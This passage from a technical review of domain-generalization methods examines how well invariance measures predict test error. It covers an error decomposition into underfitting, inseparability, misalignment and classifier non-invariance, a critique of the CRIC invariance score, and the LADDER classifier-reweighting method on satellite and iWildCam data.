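Error in the training environments predicted test error far better than any distance between feature distributions did. This supports the view that correlations in these datasets don't reverse, because on the original Colored MNIST problem, where the correlation does reverse, the networks with the lowest training error tend to do worst at test. With one formula for all environments, adding the probe-based distance or MMD made the ranking worse. The results look much better with a separate formula for each environment, but fitting each formula requires the test errors of other networks in the same new environment. Computing those errors takes labeled data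 from that environment, and anyone who has it could measure a network's accuracy directly.

Vedantam and colleagues also adjusted each measure to make its correlation with test error positive, so a positive correlation doesn't by itself mean that a larger distance goes with more errors. Overall, the average uncertainty of the predictions on unlabelled test images correlated with test error about as well as training-environment error did, but mostly because of its results on the rotated digits. Training-environment error did better on the other two collections.

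This study leaves the question open for measures of predictive invariance. All its distances compare training features with test features and test only marginal invariance, and all its networks were trained with ERM, which put no pressure on them to reduce a violation. The best evidence for a measure of predictive invariance is still the strong correlation that Wald and colleagues found between calibration error and test accuracy on Colored MNIST, although choosing models by calibration did not clearly improve accuracy on photographs. A study as large as the one by Vedantam and colleagues that measured IRMv1, V-REx and calibration between training environments, on data with natural shifts, would be far more informative.

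### Splitting test error into causes

A high test error may come from the representation or from the final classifier, and the remedy differs. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the two by computing four errors:

1. the model's error in the training environments;
2. the lowest test error that any final classifier could reach with the same representation;
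3. the test error of the classifier that is best for training and test environments combined;
4. the model's actual test error.

Error 1 counts as *underfitting*. The increase from error 1 to error 2 is *inseparability*, meaning the representation has lost information needed at test. The increase from error 2 to error 3 is *misalignment*, meaning no single classifier suits all the environments. The remaining increase is *classifier non-invariance*, meaning a good shared classifier existed but training produced a different one. The four parts add up to the test error.

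Here is the calculation for the two-bit example, with a final classifier trained by ERM in each case:

| Representation | Underfitting | Inseparability | Misalignment | Classifier non-invariance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Colour | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two models make the same number of mistakes at test for different reasons. With both bits, refitting the classifier on suitable data would solve most of the problem. With colour alone, no classifier works in every environment, so the representation has to change. The negative entries arise because colour, once reversed, predicts the label more reliably at test than it did in training. The shape model's "underfitting" is label noise, which the method can't distinguish from a failure to learn.

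Galstyan and colleagues applied this to several methods on Colored MNIST and on tumour images from different hospitals. Which part of the error was largest depended on the method, the dataset, the penalty weight and the length of training, so no single fault explains the weak results on benchmarks. On Colored MNIST, most methods made the representation invariant across the training environments but not in the unseen one, and error was lower where invariance held better in the unseen environment. On the tumour images, stronger penalties increased invariance across all the hospitals, including unseen ones, but also degraded the representation of images from the unseen hospitals.

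The tumour result is stronger evidence against the benefit of invariance, because the penalty reduced the violation and accuracy still fell. But it mainly concerns marginal and class-conditional invariance, because Galstyan and colleagues measure invariance by how well a classifier can identify the environment from the features. They also assume that class frequencies are equal across environments, which rules out data like the pneumonia X-rays. When they kept the representation fixed and changed only the classifier, even basic methods improved significantly. This agrees with the good results from retraining only the last layer.

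### A score for invariance alone

If accuracy on a few test sets is a poor way to judge invariance, one reply is to score invariance separately. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, argue that when two methods predict about equally well, the more invariant one is better, because a limited test set may not contain the shift that matters. They propose a score based on reweighting. Let $m_{e'}(Z)$ be the average label given the representation in environment $e'$, and let $p_e(X)$ be the density of the inputs in $e$. Define

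$$q_\Phi(e,e')=\mathbb{E}_{e'}\!\left[m_{e'}(Z)\,\frac{p_e(X)}{p_{e'}(X)}\right]$$

The ratio makes inputs from $e'$ look like inputs from $e$. If the representation is invariant, the result equals $q_\Phi(e,e)$, the average label in $e$. The score, called CRIC, adds up the squared differences over all pairs of environments and divides by the same sum for the raw inputs:

$$\text{CRIC}=\frac{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_\Phi(e,e')-q_\Phi(e,e)\big)^2}{\sum_{e,e'}\big(q_X(e,e')-q_X(e,e)\big)^2}$$

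ERM scores 1 by construction, and lower scores are better. Tang and Liu acknowledge that a constant representation scores 0 and that the score doesn't directly track how well a model predicts.

Estimating the score raises a more serious problem. The average label $m_{e'}$ is unknown, so Tang and Liu replace it with the trained predictor $f$, which is the same function in every environment. But for any function $f$,

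$$\mathbb{E}_{e'}\!\left[f(X)\,\frac{p_e(X)}{p_{e'}(X)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)]$$

The two quantities being compared are therefore equal whether or not the representation is invariant, so any difference between them in practice is estimation error. The same holds for the denominator. Their consistency theorem avoids this only by assuming that $f$ gives the correct average label in each environment, which is true only if the representation is already invariant.

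The estimated score also falls when a model's outputs shrink, because halving every output cuts the numerator to a quarter. On five years of American stock data, IRMv1 scored 0.168 and V-REx 0.021 in the training years. Multiplying the outputs of ERM's predictor by 0.41 and 0.14 would give the same two scores. Strong penalties often shrink predictions, and Tang and Liu don't report prediction errors for these models, which would help rule out shrinkage as the explanation. The case for scoring invariance separately is reasonable, but these results don't support it.

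### Reweighting classifiers instead of enforcing invariance

Jiang and colleagues consider the case where the best rule differs between environments. Their method, LADDER, fits a separate final classifier for each training environment and selects which of them to rely on in a new environment. It needs unlabelled inputs from the new environment.

The method learns two representations. One serves to predict the label, and the other captures the "style" of an environment, such as lighting or habitat. After training, LADDER compares the distribution of styles in the new environment with the distribution in each training environment. If $d_e$ is the distance to training environment $e$, the classifier from $e$ gets the weight

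$$w_e=\frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers only the nearest training environments and $\tau$ controls how quickly trust falls with distance. With $\tau=1$ and two hospitals at distances 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If their classifiers give a patient scores of 2 and $-1$, the combined score is 1.19, or a 77% chance of disease.

The method still relies partly on invariance, using an adversary to remove information about the environment from the representation that predicts the label. The theory behind the weights assumes that environments with similar styles have similar prediction rules.

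The table gives the results in percent. ARM-CML is an earlier method that adjusts its predictions using an average computed from unlabelled images in the new environment.

| Method | Satellite images, accuracy | Satellite images, worst region | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 47.9 | 29.5 | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 44.4 | 4.5 |
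| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 61.7 | 11.6 |

On the satellite images, about 85% of the gain in accuracy over ERM remains when all the classifiers get equal weight, so little of it comes from matching styles. On iWildCam, by contrast, the weights raise accuracy by 17 points over equal weights, but macro F1 ends up about the same as for ERM. LADDER probably does better mainly on common species, perhaps because a classifier from a similar location has learned which animals are likely there. LADDER also has access to other pictures from the same camera, which ERM and IRM lack.

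Reweighting works only if some training environment resembles the new one. In the two-bit example, shape and colour agree in 70% of images in one training environment, 65% in the other, and 30% in the test environment, so unlabelled data would be enough to tell that the test environment is unusual. But the classifiers from both training environments rely more on colour than on shape, so every weighted average of them does too, and is wrong on 90% of test images.
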